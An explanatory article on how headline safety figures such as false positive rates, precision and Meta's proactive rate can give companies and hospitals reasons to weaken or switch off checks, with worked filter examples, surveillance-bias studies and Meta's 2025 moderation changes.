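# How advertised safety metrics affect which safety checks are switched off

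## What do published safety figures measure?

A check is any safeguard that detects or stops something harmful, such as a filter, an alarm, an automatic brake or a test before release. A safety metric is a number that describes how well a check works. Companies publish safety metrics for spam filters, content moderation, alarms, self-driving cars and AI models, and they often pick one to advertise, such as zero false positives, a low refusal rate or a pass rate on a benchmark. A check's headline figure is the single number a company uses to advertise or report its quality.

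A developer can improve a published safety figure by making the underlying check more accurate. Often, weakening the check or switching it off also improves the figure, and readers cannot tell from the figure alone which the developer did. Determining whether a company weakened or switched off a check, and whether it did so to improve the figure, requires evidence from that case.

### One filter, several error rates

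Suppose a social network's filter examines 1,000,000 items a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 1,400 items, of which 880 are harmful and 520 are harmless, and misses the other 120 harmful items. Each of the 520 is a false positive, meaning a harmless item that a check flags or blocks. An AI model's refusal of a harmless request, known as over-refusal, is also a false positive.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
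|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of harmless items flagged | 520 / 999,000 | 0.052% |
| Miss rate, or false negative rate: share of harmful items not flagged | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |
| Precision: share of flagged items that really are harmful | 880 / 1,400 | 62.9% |
| Share of all items wrongly flagged | 520 / 1,000,000 | 0.052% |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | 999,360 / 1,000,000 | 99.94% |

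Researchers often report recall, the share of harmful items caught, which is the miss rate turned round (here 88%).

The company can truthfully advertise that its filter leaves 99.95% of harmless items alone, and a critic can truthfully reply that 37% of its flags are wrong. Both figures come from the same 520 harmless items that the filter flagged, which the company divides by all 999,000 harmless items and the critic by all 1,400 flagged items. Neither figure includes the 120 harmful items that the filter missed.

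London's Metropolitan Police, for example, scan faces in the street and compare them with a watchlist of wanted people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The force itself cites the lower rate, which the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported as ten false alerts from more than three million faces. As a share of alerts, the same ten errors come to 0.5%, over a thousand times as much. Both are good results, but neither counts the wanted people who walked past the cameras unrecognised.

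Accuracy is the least useful of these figures when harm is rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. It was nearly 95% accurate but found only 33% of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate. In the million-item example, a filter that flags nothing has zero false positives and is 99.9% accurate, but its miss rate is 100% and its precision is undefined because there are no flags to divide by. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the term, and Wei and colleagues warn that a platform could report whichever measure makes it look best.

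Accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a check makes, even on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave a range of AI models the same items to moderate. Google's Gemma-2-9B was 83% accurate and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini 85%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged under 6% of the harmless items and missed 25% of the harmful ones. At the extremes, one model flagged 85% of the harmless items, and another flagged 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

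### Thresholds

Many automated checks give each item a confidence score and act only if it reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. The police systems that POST describes use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and discard any weaker match. Raising a threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

Suppose the operator of the example filter raises its threshold until it flags 700 items a day instead of 1,400. Of those 700, 600 are harmful and 100 are harmless. The false positive rate falls from 0.052% to 0.010%, precision rises from 63% to 86%, and accuracy rises from 99.94% to 99.95%. But the filter now misses 400 harmful items a day, up from 120. The miss rate is the only figure in the table that gets worse, so an operator who publishes any of the others can report an improvement.

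A false positive rate means little without the miss rate at the same threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) notes that operators often need safety classifiers to keep false positives below 1%. It compares AI models that reason step by step before judging a text with the same models answering directly. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but the models caught less harm when they reasoned if false positives were held to the very low rates that matter in practice.

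The rule for acting can also lose harm that the score has found. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, on 2,332 messages written by AI models. For English messages about gambling, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless perfectly. Its recommended action still let 14.4% of the harmful ones pass. On those messages a plain cut-off on the score would have caught every one without a single false positive. (A firm that the vendor had engaged paid for the study; Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.)

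### Rare harms and small tests

Prevalence is the share of everything viewed or sent that is harmful, 0.1% in the example. Precision depends on it as well as on the filter:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

If the filter stays exactly as it is and only the amount of harm changes, precision moves a long way.

| Harmful items per million | Caught | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
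|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,800 | 515 | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 880 | 520 | 62.9% |
| 100 | 88 | 520 | 14.5% |

A filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls when harmful content becomes rarer, even if the filter doesn't change. Correct flags decline with the amount of harm, while false positives stay nearly constant because they come from the much larger body of harmless content. A company whose precision has risen may therefore have a better filter, a higher threshold for flagging, or more harm on its platform. The same caution applies to the precision figure that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published for its removals.

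Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for attackers, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. A lecture from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* calculates that if 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time on both attacks and ordinary traffic, about 92% of its alarms are false. The lecture adds that operators may then disable the system or ignore it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows that at 1% prevalence, a tool must be 99 times likelier to flag a true case than a false one for half its flags to be right. At the 0.1% prevalence in the filter example, it must be 999 times likelier. The example filter is about 1,700 times likelier, and more than a third of its flags are still wrong.

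*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect outside safety, using a detector that looks for the jump in share prices after a major US economic announcement. On a set of dates that all had real announcements, none of the detections were false. The share of false detections was 9% on a second set, where 82% of dates had announcements, and 81.7% on a third, where about 10% did. Precision on the third set was therefore 18.3%, compared with an average of 95.5% on the first two.

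A false positive rate alone can be a poor guide to how well a system works, as police cameras at London railway stations show. The British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. One in 330,000 is about 0.0003%, the rate that the Metropolitan Police advertise. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the count had passed 500,000 faces by the end of September, still with one false match and no arrests. A single alert is far too few to estimate precision reliably, but the British Transport Police and Metropolitan Police operations look equally good when compared only by false positive rate.

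Small tests also leave the false-positive rate uncertain. In three of six categories, Tuzhykov found no false positives among 115 to 118 harmless English messages. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct if 1% of traffic were harmful, and the filter in the example would flag about 32,000 harmless items every day. A tester would need about 7,400 harmless messages in a row without an error to rule out a rate above the example filter's 0.052%. Most of Tuzhykov's harmless messages were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer mistakes, but the test cannot establish how many fewer.

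### Why misses are harder to count

All of the filter's false positives are among the 1,400 items it flagged. The operator has a list of those items, and people whose harmless posts vanish may complain. Someone can estimate precision by labeling a random sample from the list. About 57 labels would be enough to estimate the example filter's precision to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, according to the formula in Wei and colleagues.

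The 120 misses are scattered among 998,600 items that the filter passed, about one in 8,300. To find any, someone has to sample the unflagged items and read many harmless ones. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth takes 95,941 labels. The same formula gives about 800,000 for the example's rate. They also describe a method that needs fewer labels, in which a second classifier groups the unflagged items by how suspicious they look and labellers sample from each group. This saved between 15% and 42% of the work on six Reddit forums and up to half in their simulations, but even halving the work would leave about 400,000 items to label in the example.

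Using an AI model to label items brings back the problem of rare harms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that when violations are rare, the labeller's false positives make up most of the estimate. If an AI labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items, it will report roughly nine times as much missed harm as the example filter actually misses. To correct for this, the operator must first measure the labeller's error rate against human judgements.

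The term "false negative rate" can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues use it for the share of unflagged items that are harmful, which is 0.012% in the example. It more commonly means the miss rate, which is 12%.

Facebook long reported a "proactive rate" for hate speech, the share of the posts it acted on that it had found before any user reported them. That rate was above 97% when Facebook (2021) conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company prefers prevalence, which Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes as sampling content and labelling how much of it should not be there, with each item counted by how often people see it. Prevalence is useful because it includes content that nobody detects or reports, which can be a bigger reason for exposure than slow removal (Facebook, 2019). It is still not a miss rate, because it also changes when people post more harmful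 material or when the site shows that material to fewer people.

### Ways to weaken a check

A developer without a better filter can reduce false positives in several ways, but all of them make the check either catch less or trigger less of a response when it catches something. Some are reasonable in the right place, and they may be justified when a check is nearly always wrong.

- Disable it. The example filter's 520 false positives disappear, along with its 880 catches.
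- Raise its threshold. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, suggests adjusting thresholds to avoid over-filtering while keeping some of the benefit. How much benefit remains depends on the miss rate at the new setting.
- Narrow its scope. If the filter covers only half the traffic, and harm is spread evenly, it makes 260 false positives and catches 440 harmful items. Precision stays at 62.9%. The miss rate also stays at 12% if the company counts only the traffic it still checks; over all traffic it is 56%.
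- Delay its action. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for network alarms, because acting on every signal is costly when most are false. On a social network a delay can undo the point of a catch: Facebook gives the example of hate speech that a million people see within ten minutes.
- Leave the decision to a person. Hu found that sending the items a model was least sure of to human reviewers lowered the error rate on the rest, for every model tested. That gain assumes reviewers with time to look. If nobody reads the queue, the harmful item stays up.
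- Hide its output. The check goes on running and its log looks the same, but the alert no longer reaches anyone, or arrives marked as less urgent. Tuteliq's service has a "helpline" setting of this sort, meant for conversations where a counsellor is present. When Tuzhykov declared it, seven harmful messages lost their flag and one gained one, although a software update between the two runs may account for part of the change.

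## How can a published figure get a check removed?

A published figure can lead a company to remove a check when it includes the check's mistakes but omits most of the problems the check catches. Splitting the million-item filter into its parts shows how this happens.

### Three checks in one filter

Suppose the filter consists of three checks, each looking for a different kind of harm, and no two of them flag the same item.

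| Check | Harmful items caught | False positives | Precision | Catches per false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 20 | 96.8% | 30 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 66.7% | 2 |
| C | 80 | 400 | 16.7% | 0.2 |
| Whole filter | 880 | 520 | 62.9% | 1.7 |

Check C produces 77% of the false positives and only 9% of the catches. A company that advertises how rarely it blocks harmless items could end up removing C like this:

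1. The company publishes its number of false positives, or promises to cut it by a certain date.
2. Managers pass the target to the team that runs the filter.
3. The team breaks the number down by check and finds that most of it comes from C.
4. The team weighs repairing C against switching it off. A repair needs new examples, retraining and testing, and may fail. Switching C off takes a moment and is certain to bring the number down.
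5. The team switches C off. The next published figure shows the improvement but not the harmful items that C used to catch.

False positives fall from 520 a day to 120, a 77% drop, and precision rises from 62.9% to 87.0%. Misses rise from 120 a day to 200, and the miss rate from 12% to 20%. No one has to lie at any step, and all the numbers the company publishes are true.

Whether a removal improves the headline figure depends on which figure the company has chosen.

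| Checks left running | Misses | False positives | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 120 | 520 | 62.9% | 99.936% |
| A and B | 200 | 120 | 87.0% | 99.968% |
| A and C | 320 | 420 | 61.8% | 99.926% |
| A only | 400 | 20 | 96.8% | 99.958% |
| None | 1,000 | 0 | undefined | 99.900% |

Precision rises only when the removed check was less precise than the filter as a whole. Removing C therefore raises precision, while removing B and keeping C lowers it slightly. Accuracy rises only when the removed check produced more false positives than catches. The number of false positives, however, falls whenever a team removes a check that produces any, so a team with imperfect checks can guarantee zero only by switching them all off.

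### Which check goes first?

Suppose the company caps false positives and asks the team to catch as much harm as it can within that limit. The team should rank the checks by catches per false positive and keep them from the top down until it reaches the cap. With a cap of 120 it keeps A and B, and with a cap of 20 it keeps only A.

Suppose a check catches *c* harmful items and makes *f* false positives when run on all traffic, and the team runs it on a share *x* of the traffic (between 0 and 1). The team wants to maximize the sum of *c·x* over all checks while keeping the sum of *f·x* at or below the cap. Allowing C one more false positive gains 0.2 catches, while allowing B one more gains 2, so a team that runs C while part of B is off can always catch more by moving some of the allowance from C to B. The same argument applies to any pair of checks, so at most one check ends up running on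 only part of the traffic. If the team can only switch whole checks on or off, following the ranking may leave part of the cap unused, and another combination occasionally catches more.

Where checks overlap, only the catches that no other check would make should count. If check A would also catch 70 of the 80 items that check C catches, removing C means 10 fewer items are caught.

This rule treats all harmful items as equally bad. Suppose that A and B catch spam, C catches credible threats of violence, and one threat matters as much as 50 pieces of spam. C's 80 catches are then worth 4,000 pieces of spam, or 10 for each false positive, compared with 2 for B. The team should now remove B before C, as it should whenever one threat matters more than 10 pieces of spam. Removing B would let through 4% of the harm that the filter prevents, weighted by severity, and removing C would let through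 83%. Even under the tight cap of 120, the team would prevent more harm by keeping A and running C on a quarter of the traffic than by keeping A and B. A count of false positives doesn't reflect the severity of what each check catches, so a team that uses it as a target will remove C first whatever C catches.

Checks for rare harms are especially at risk of removal, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer. If the harm that A looks for became 150 times rarer, A would catch 4 items a day and still make about 20 false positives. Its ratio of catches to false positives would fall from 30 to 0.2, the same as C's, even though the check itself hadn't changed. A well-built check for a rare, severe harm can therefore rank below a mediocre check for a common, minor one.

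### Complaints and silence

The company would regularly get angry messages about C's 400 false positives. If it removed C, it would get far fewer about the 80 harmful items that C catches each day, because a fraud victim may never learn that a filter could have stopped the fraud.

When a check is removed, the problems it would have caught can go unnoticed. Blood clots in the legs, for example, often cause no symptoms. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis and outcomes*, the plan for a study of intensive-care patients, cites earlier work in which injured patients had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots that the scans found. A hospital that stopped such scans would not know about most of those clots at the time. Some clots later reach the lungs and kill, so the harm can come long after the decision to stop scanning.

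Complaints give a company a reason to remove C even if it publishes no figure. When a company advertises a low error rate and then drops an unpopular check, it is therefore hard to establish whether it did so for the sake of the advertisement or because users were tired of the check.

### When a measure becomes a target

Economists and social scientists described this kind of problem long before automated filters existed, and the best-known statement of it is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by the amount of money in circulation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart (2018) recalls in *Goodhart's law* that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart told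 a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Precision in the example follows this pattern. A rise may well mean a better filter while nobody is trying to raise precision, but once a team has a target for it, the same rise may mean that C is off. The law is a loose generalisation, and Goodhart describes the original remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The law is not evidence that a target caused the removal of any particular check.

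Goodhart goes beyond the slogan by arguing that authorities want to show they met the targets they set, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. A company that sets a target for its own filter, then measures and publishes the result, has the same motive to claim success and, like the people an authority regulates, has the opportunity to manipulate the result.

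Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, is that the more a number counts in decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's examples include police departments judged by the share of crimes they solve. Some failed to record complaints, or waited to record them until they had solved the crime, and outsiders could hardly catch them because nobody else kept a list. Goodhart's law is mainly about a number that stops being informative, while Campbell's also covers harm to the work itself, such as the 80 more harmful items a day that get past the filter.

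Neither law explains why people who want to do a good job would let this happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation that needs no dishonesty. Their model has an employer and a worker with several tasks. The worker chooses how much effort *t* to put into each task, at a personal cost *C(t)*. The employer cannot see the effort, only a noisy measure of performance, *x* = *μ(t)* + *ε*, where *μ(t)* is what the effort produces on average and *ε* is random error. The wage is a fixed sum *β* plus a bonus rate *α* for each unit of measured performance. In money terms the worker's position is worth

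αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

This is the expected wage, minus the cost of the effort, minus a deduction for risk. The deduction grows with the worker's dislike of risk (*r*) and with the size of the measurement errors (*Σ*).

In the main version of the model, the cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. The worker gives each hour to the task where it adds most to the wage. Let one task be cutting false positives and the other catching harm, and suppose the employer can count false positives but has no measure of misses. The bonus rate for catching harm is then zero, and any bonus for cutting false positives draws effort away from catching harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks that compete with it become harder to measure. In the extreme case a fixed wage with no bonus is best, even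 if the employer could measure one task perfectly. (This result assumes that people will do some work on both tasks without a bonus.)

Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests cover. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise produce more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

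A teacher who drills pupils for a test has to do the drilling, whereas switching off C takes less work than keeping it. The incentive to remove C may therefore be stronger than the incentive to shift effort in the model's main version. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. As a remedy, one team could work on false positives while another looked for misses, though this would protect C only if the first team could not switch it off.

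### Figures that count only what someone finds

Even an accurate check can be at risk of removal. Some published figures count the harm itself, such as hospital infections, and the count depends on how thoroughly staff look for it. Suppose two hospitals each have 10 blood clots per 1,000 surgical patients. One scans many patients and finds 9 of the 10. The other scans only patients with obvious symptoms and finds 4. The second hospital's published rate is less than half the first's, and the first could match it by scanning fewer patients.

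Medical researchers call this surveillance bias. Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University warned about it in a commentary in the medical journal JAMA. According to HealthExec's *JAMA commentary*, they argued that the science of measuring outcomes lagged behind the desire to publish them.

In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (2013), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues then tested whether the bias affected published clot rates in the United States. Venous thromboembolism is a clot in a vein, typically deep in the leg, that may travel to the lungs. They counted scans and clots in insurance claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and adjusted the clot rates for how sick the patients were. The claims covered 954,926 patients who left 2,786 hospitals after one of 11 major operations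 in 2009 and 2010. They also used published quality data and a survey of hospitals' size and accreditations.

Hospitals that did more to prevent clots had slightly higher clot rates, though the link accounted for only 4% of the variation. If the clot rate measured the quality of care, their rates should have been lower. The quarter of hospitals with the most marks of quality, such as accreditations, followed the rules on preventing clots a little more often than the quarter with the fewest (95.5% against 93.3%), but had more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8).

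Hospitals that scanned more patients for clots recorded more of them. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least performed 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients. The quarter that scanned most performed 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000. If the whole gap came from scanning, a hospital in the top quarter could cut its published rate by 63% by scanning as little as the bottom quarter, without preventing any clots.

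Most of the argument has been about that "if". One objection was that insurance claims are a crude record of who had a clot. Researchers repeated the analysis with clinical records from 208 hospitals and found a smaller gap in the same direction. Clots were recorded in 1.13% of patients at the hospitals that scanned least and 1.92% at those that scanned most.

A harder objection is that hospitals may scan more because their patients have more clots. *Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015) examined 25,975 surgical patients at 79 US veterans' hospitals. Again, hospitals that scanned more found more clots during the stay. Hospitals with more clots during the stay also tended to have more after discharge, which suggests that patients at some hospitals really did have more clots. But Chung, Ju and colleagues concluded in *Evaluation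 of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging utilisation* (2014) that non-clinical forces, including the local market, mostly determine how much a hospital scans. Both explanations probably account for part of the gap.

It is also unclear how much the extra scans help patients. The veterans' hospitals that scanned more did not have fewer clots after discharge. But only 114 patients had such a clot, fewer than two per hospital, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared 16 studies that reported how many patients had a CT scan for clots in the lungs. Studies with more scanning found more clots overall, but not clearly more outside the smallest branches of the lung's arteries. Some of the clots a hospital stops finding when it scans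 less may therefore matter little, but the published rate counts such clots along with the dangerous ones.

According to MDedge, JAMA deputy editor Edwin Livingston wrote in an editorial on the 2013 study that hospitals might also be giving preventive treatment to many patients unlikely to benefit, because the rules relied on older guidelines that overestimated its value.

Bilimoria and colleagues showed that a hospital would have a better published rate if it scanned less. They compared hospitals over a single period, before payments depended on the rate, so they did not show that any hospital had scanned less to improve its rate.

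### Did hospitals test less?

Infections allow a more direct test. Patients in intensive care often have a central line, a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. Doctors confirm such an infection with a blood culture, in which a lab tries to grow bacteria from a blood sample. If doctors order fewer cultures, the hospital reports fewer infections.

In *Impact of Mandatory Public Reporting of Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections*, Flett, Ozonoff and colleagues (2015) looked for a drop in testing by comparing blood culture rates at 17 children's hospitals before and after their states made reporting compulsory. The rate was 3% higher afterwards in children's intensive care and 6% higher in newborns' intensive care, but neither change was statistically significant. Antibiotic use did not change significantly either, which matters because a doctor who suspected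 an infection but avoided the test might have treated it anyway. The study rules out a collapse in testing, but its margins of error allow a fall of up to 18% in children's units and 15% in newborns' units.

The researchers also followed four hospitals in states without a compulsory reporting law. Cultures and antibiotic use declined slightly over the years in both groups. Someone who looked only at the hospitals with compulsory reporting might have blamed the law for the decline.

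STAT's *'This is like health care's dirty little secret'* (2025) summarised an investigation by the reporter Tara Bannow, who found some hospitals discouraging tests to avoid fines for reporting too many infections. Ten years earlier, Flett and colleagues had not found this behaviour, but both findings can be true. Flett and colleagues studied the average effect of publication on one kind of test, while Bannow investigated fines. A practice confined to some hospitals may also have too little effect to show in an average.

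Other evidence suggests that the pressure is widespread but does not measure how often hospitals give in to it. In a survey described by the University of Maryland School of Medicine, infection-control experts reported feeling pressure to find ways to avoid reporting cases. The researchers still thought that mandatory reporting had broadly improved care. According to KFF Health News, a US government inspector general found that Medicare should have examined 96 hospitals in depth because of odd infection data from 2013 and 2014. The warning signs included improbably low rates and claims that nearly every infection had begun before the patient arrived. Odd data can have innocent causes, and without those reviews nobody knows how many of the 96 hospitals manipulated their figures.

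### When removing a check is right

Reducing testing is sometimes good medical practice. Madden, Weinstein and Sifri (2018), in *Diagnostic Stewardship for Healthcare-Associated Infections*, point out that a false-positive test gives a patient the wrong diagnosis, which costs money and may cause harm. Many hospital patients carry the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* without being ill from it, and a sensitive genetic test cannot distinguish them from patients who have the infection.

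In *A business case for diagnostic stewardship*, Turbett, Daragiati and colleagues (2026) recommend following the genetic test with a second test for the toxin that causes the illness. Hospitals that did so reported about half as many infections acquired on their wards and used about 40% less of the antibiotics that treat them. The toxin test misses some real infections, so part of these reductions may reflect missed cases. The paper also recommends that laboratories grow bacteria from urine samples only if the samples show signs of inflammation. Such protocols usually exempt infants, pregnant women and patients about to have urological surgery, for whom a missed infection could be serious. The hospital is then weighting tests by severity, because it drops those of low value and keeps those that guard against the worst outcomes.

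Removing check C can be right for similar reasons. C blocks five harmless items for every harmful one it catches, so it is worth keeping only if stopping one harmful item does more good than five wrongful blocks do harm. That probably isn't true for mild spam. People can also learn to ignore correct alarms when a check is usually wrong.

Good and bad reasons can lead to the same decision, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge. Turbett and colleagues estimate that their five changes would save a typical 200-bed hospital about $2.5 million to $2.8 million a year in laboratory and clinical costs. They add that better scores on reported infections could bring another $200,000 to $600,000, along with better grades from Leapfrog, which publishes hospital safety ratings. A hospital board that approved the plan might care mainly about patients, costs or ratings. *Diagnostic stewardship to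 improve patient outcomes and healthcare-associated infection (HAI) metrics* supports discouraging inappropriate tests but opposes changing tests solely to affect a reported number. That is a sound rule for a hospital to follow, but outsiders can enforce it only if they can find out why the hospital changed its testing.

### Five questions for each case

To tell whether a published figure led to the removal or weakening of a check, one needs to ask five questions.

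1. **Was the figure public?** An internal target can do the same damage. A case that involves only an internal target is evidence about targets in general, and only indirectly about advertising.
2. **Did the figure come first?** A company cannot have removed a check because of a figure that it only thought of publishing later. What counts is when the company chose or promised the figure, which may be well before it appeared.
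3. **Do documents link the figure to the change?** The best evidence is a memo, message or testimony in which someone chooses removal over repair for the sake of the figure. A document that lists a better figure among several benefits, as the hospital business case does, is much weaker.
4. **Did misses rise?** Someone has to count them by a method that doesn't depend on the removed check. The answer bears on harm more than on cause, because a company may remove a useless check purely for the sake of a figure and let almost nothing extra through.
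5. **What else could explain the change?** Common rivals are cost, complaints, legal or political pressure, a better replacement and a general trend. Comparison with similar organisations that published no such figure, like the four hospitals in states without a reporting law, can rule out a general trend.

If the answer to each of the first three questions is yes and no other explanation fits as well, that is good evidence that the figure caused the change. If only the first two answers are yes, the figure accompanied the change but may not have caused it. For the 2013 clot study, only the first answer is yes, because the study observed no change in scanning. Bannow's investigation comes closer to a full case because it reports hospitals' motive as well as their conduct, but nobody has counted the infections that went undetected because a hospital had discouraged the test.

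## What did Meta switch off as it reported fewer mistakes?

For years Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, advertised how much harmful content its filters found. In January 2025 it began instead to stress how few mistakes they made, and over the next few months it turned off some of the filters. Meta announced the change itself, and its reports contain much of the evidence about what harm the change did.

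### The proactive rate

The older headline figure was the proactive rate, the share of removed content that Facebook found before users reported it. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) lists it among the metrics the company published across ten of its policies. *Promoting Safety and Expression*, a Meta page for the general public, gives as its "impact highlight" that the company found more than 95% of the hate speech it removed from Facebook before any user reported it.

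By this definition, every automatic removal raises the rate, even a mistaken one. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, 90 found by its filters and 10 reported by users, for a proactive rate of 90%. If it adds a crude filter that removes another 100 posts, the rate rises to 95%, even if all 100 are harmless. Switching that filter off would lower the rate to 90% again, so the metric gave Meta a reason to keep bad filters running.

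Meta published how many removals users appealed and how many posts it restored, but it had no estimate of how many removals were wrong. The accounting firm EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), but those figures did not include an error rate.

Facebook counted more removals as progress. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) attributed a rise in hate speech removals, from 25.2 million to 31.5 million in one quarter, to better proactive detection. Hate speech made up a slightly smaller share of views in the same quarter, so some of the extra removals were probably correct, but nobody outside the company could tell how many were mistakes.

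### The change of January 2025

In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that "our error rates are too high", as quoted by Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. A month later Zuckerberg (2025), the chief executive, announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would change its filters. They had scanned for violations of every kind, but would now focus on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on milder violations only after a user reported them. It would also require much higher confidence before the filters removed a post. Zuckerberg acknowledged that these changes meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

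On the same day, Zuckerberg ended fact-checking in the United States, lifted restrictions on what people could say about topics such as immigration and gender, and said that Meta would again recommend political posts. These changes complicate every later comparison. Along with the plan to cut back its filters, Meta promised to publish statistics about its moderation mistakes (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

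In December 2024, Meta removed millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). The estimate excluded its actions against large spam attacks.

If that is roughly right, Meta was right to switch off some filters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group that often criticises Meta, agreed that automated flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes" and pointed to reports that some of these had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence.

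### What Meta turned off

In May 2025 Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. It listed some of the steps behind the fall:

- It audited its automated systems, found the ones that made too many mistakes, and turned those off "while we focus on improving them".
- It gave other classifiers additional signals to make them more accurate.
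- It raised the thresholds at which automated systems remove content.
- In some cases it required several layers of review before a removal.

Of these, only the additional signals improve a check without making it catch less or act later. The audit closely resembles the removal of check C in the worked example, where a team breaks its mistakes down by check and switches off the worst one. Meta didn't name the systems it had turned off or disclose what they had been catching. Its summaries of the next three reports, which run to March 2026, don't mention any of them being turned back on.

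Removals across Facebook and Instagram immediately fell by a third, from about 2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to WIRED. Facebook's spam removals halved, from 730 million to 366 million, and its removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

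Meta's old headline figure, the proactive rate, got worse as the new one improved. Meta acknowledged that the rate had fallen across a range of policy areas, partly because of the changes. Social Media Today put the drop for bullying and harassment at 20% over three quarters.

### How much of the improvement came from removing less?

A company that removes fewer posts will wrongly remove fewer posts, even if its filters are no more accurate. The digital rights group SMEX raised this objection to Meta's May 2025 claim that it was making fewer mistakes, calling the drop a by-product of reduced enforcement. For example, if 15 of every 100 removals were mistakes, the middle of Meta's estimate, cutting removals by a third and mistakes by half would lower the error share from 15% to about 11%.

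| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100 | 67 |
| Wrongful removals | 15 | 7.5 |
| Correct removals | 85 | 59 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 15% | 11% |

Mistakes have halved, but a removal is only about a quarter less likely to be wrong. At least half of the improvement comes from removing less. If the error share had stayed at 15%, removing a third less would have cut mistakes from 15 to 10 for every 100 removals Meta used to make, which is two-thirds of the improvement. If the better error share is counted first, removing less accounts for half. Out of the same 100, Meta also makes 26 fewer correct removals, more than three for every mistake it avoids.

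The illustration combines figures that aren't fully comparable. The halving of mistakes is for the United States, while WIRED's totals are worldwide. Meta's error estimate excludes large spam attacks, but Facebook spam makes up 364 million of the 800 million drop in removals. Engadget also reported that Facebook removed 1 billion fake accounts, down from 1.4 billion. If WIRED's total includes those, spam and fake accounts explain nearly the whole drop. Some of the 26 lost removals may also be posts that Meta's looser rules now allow.

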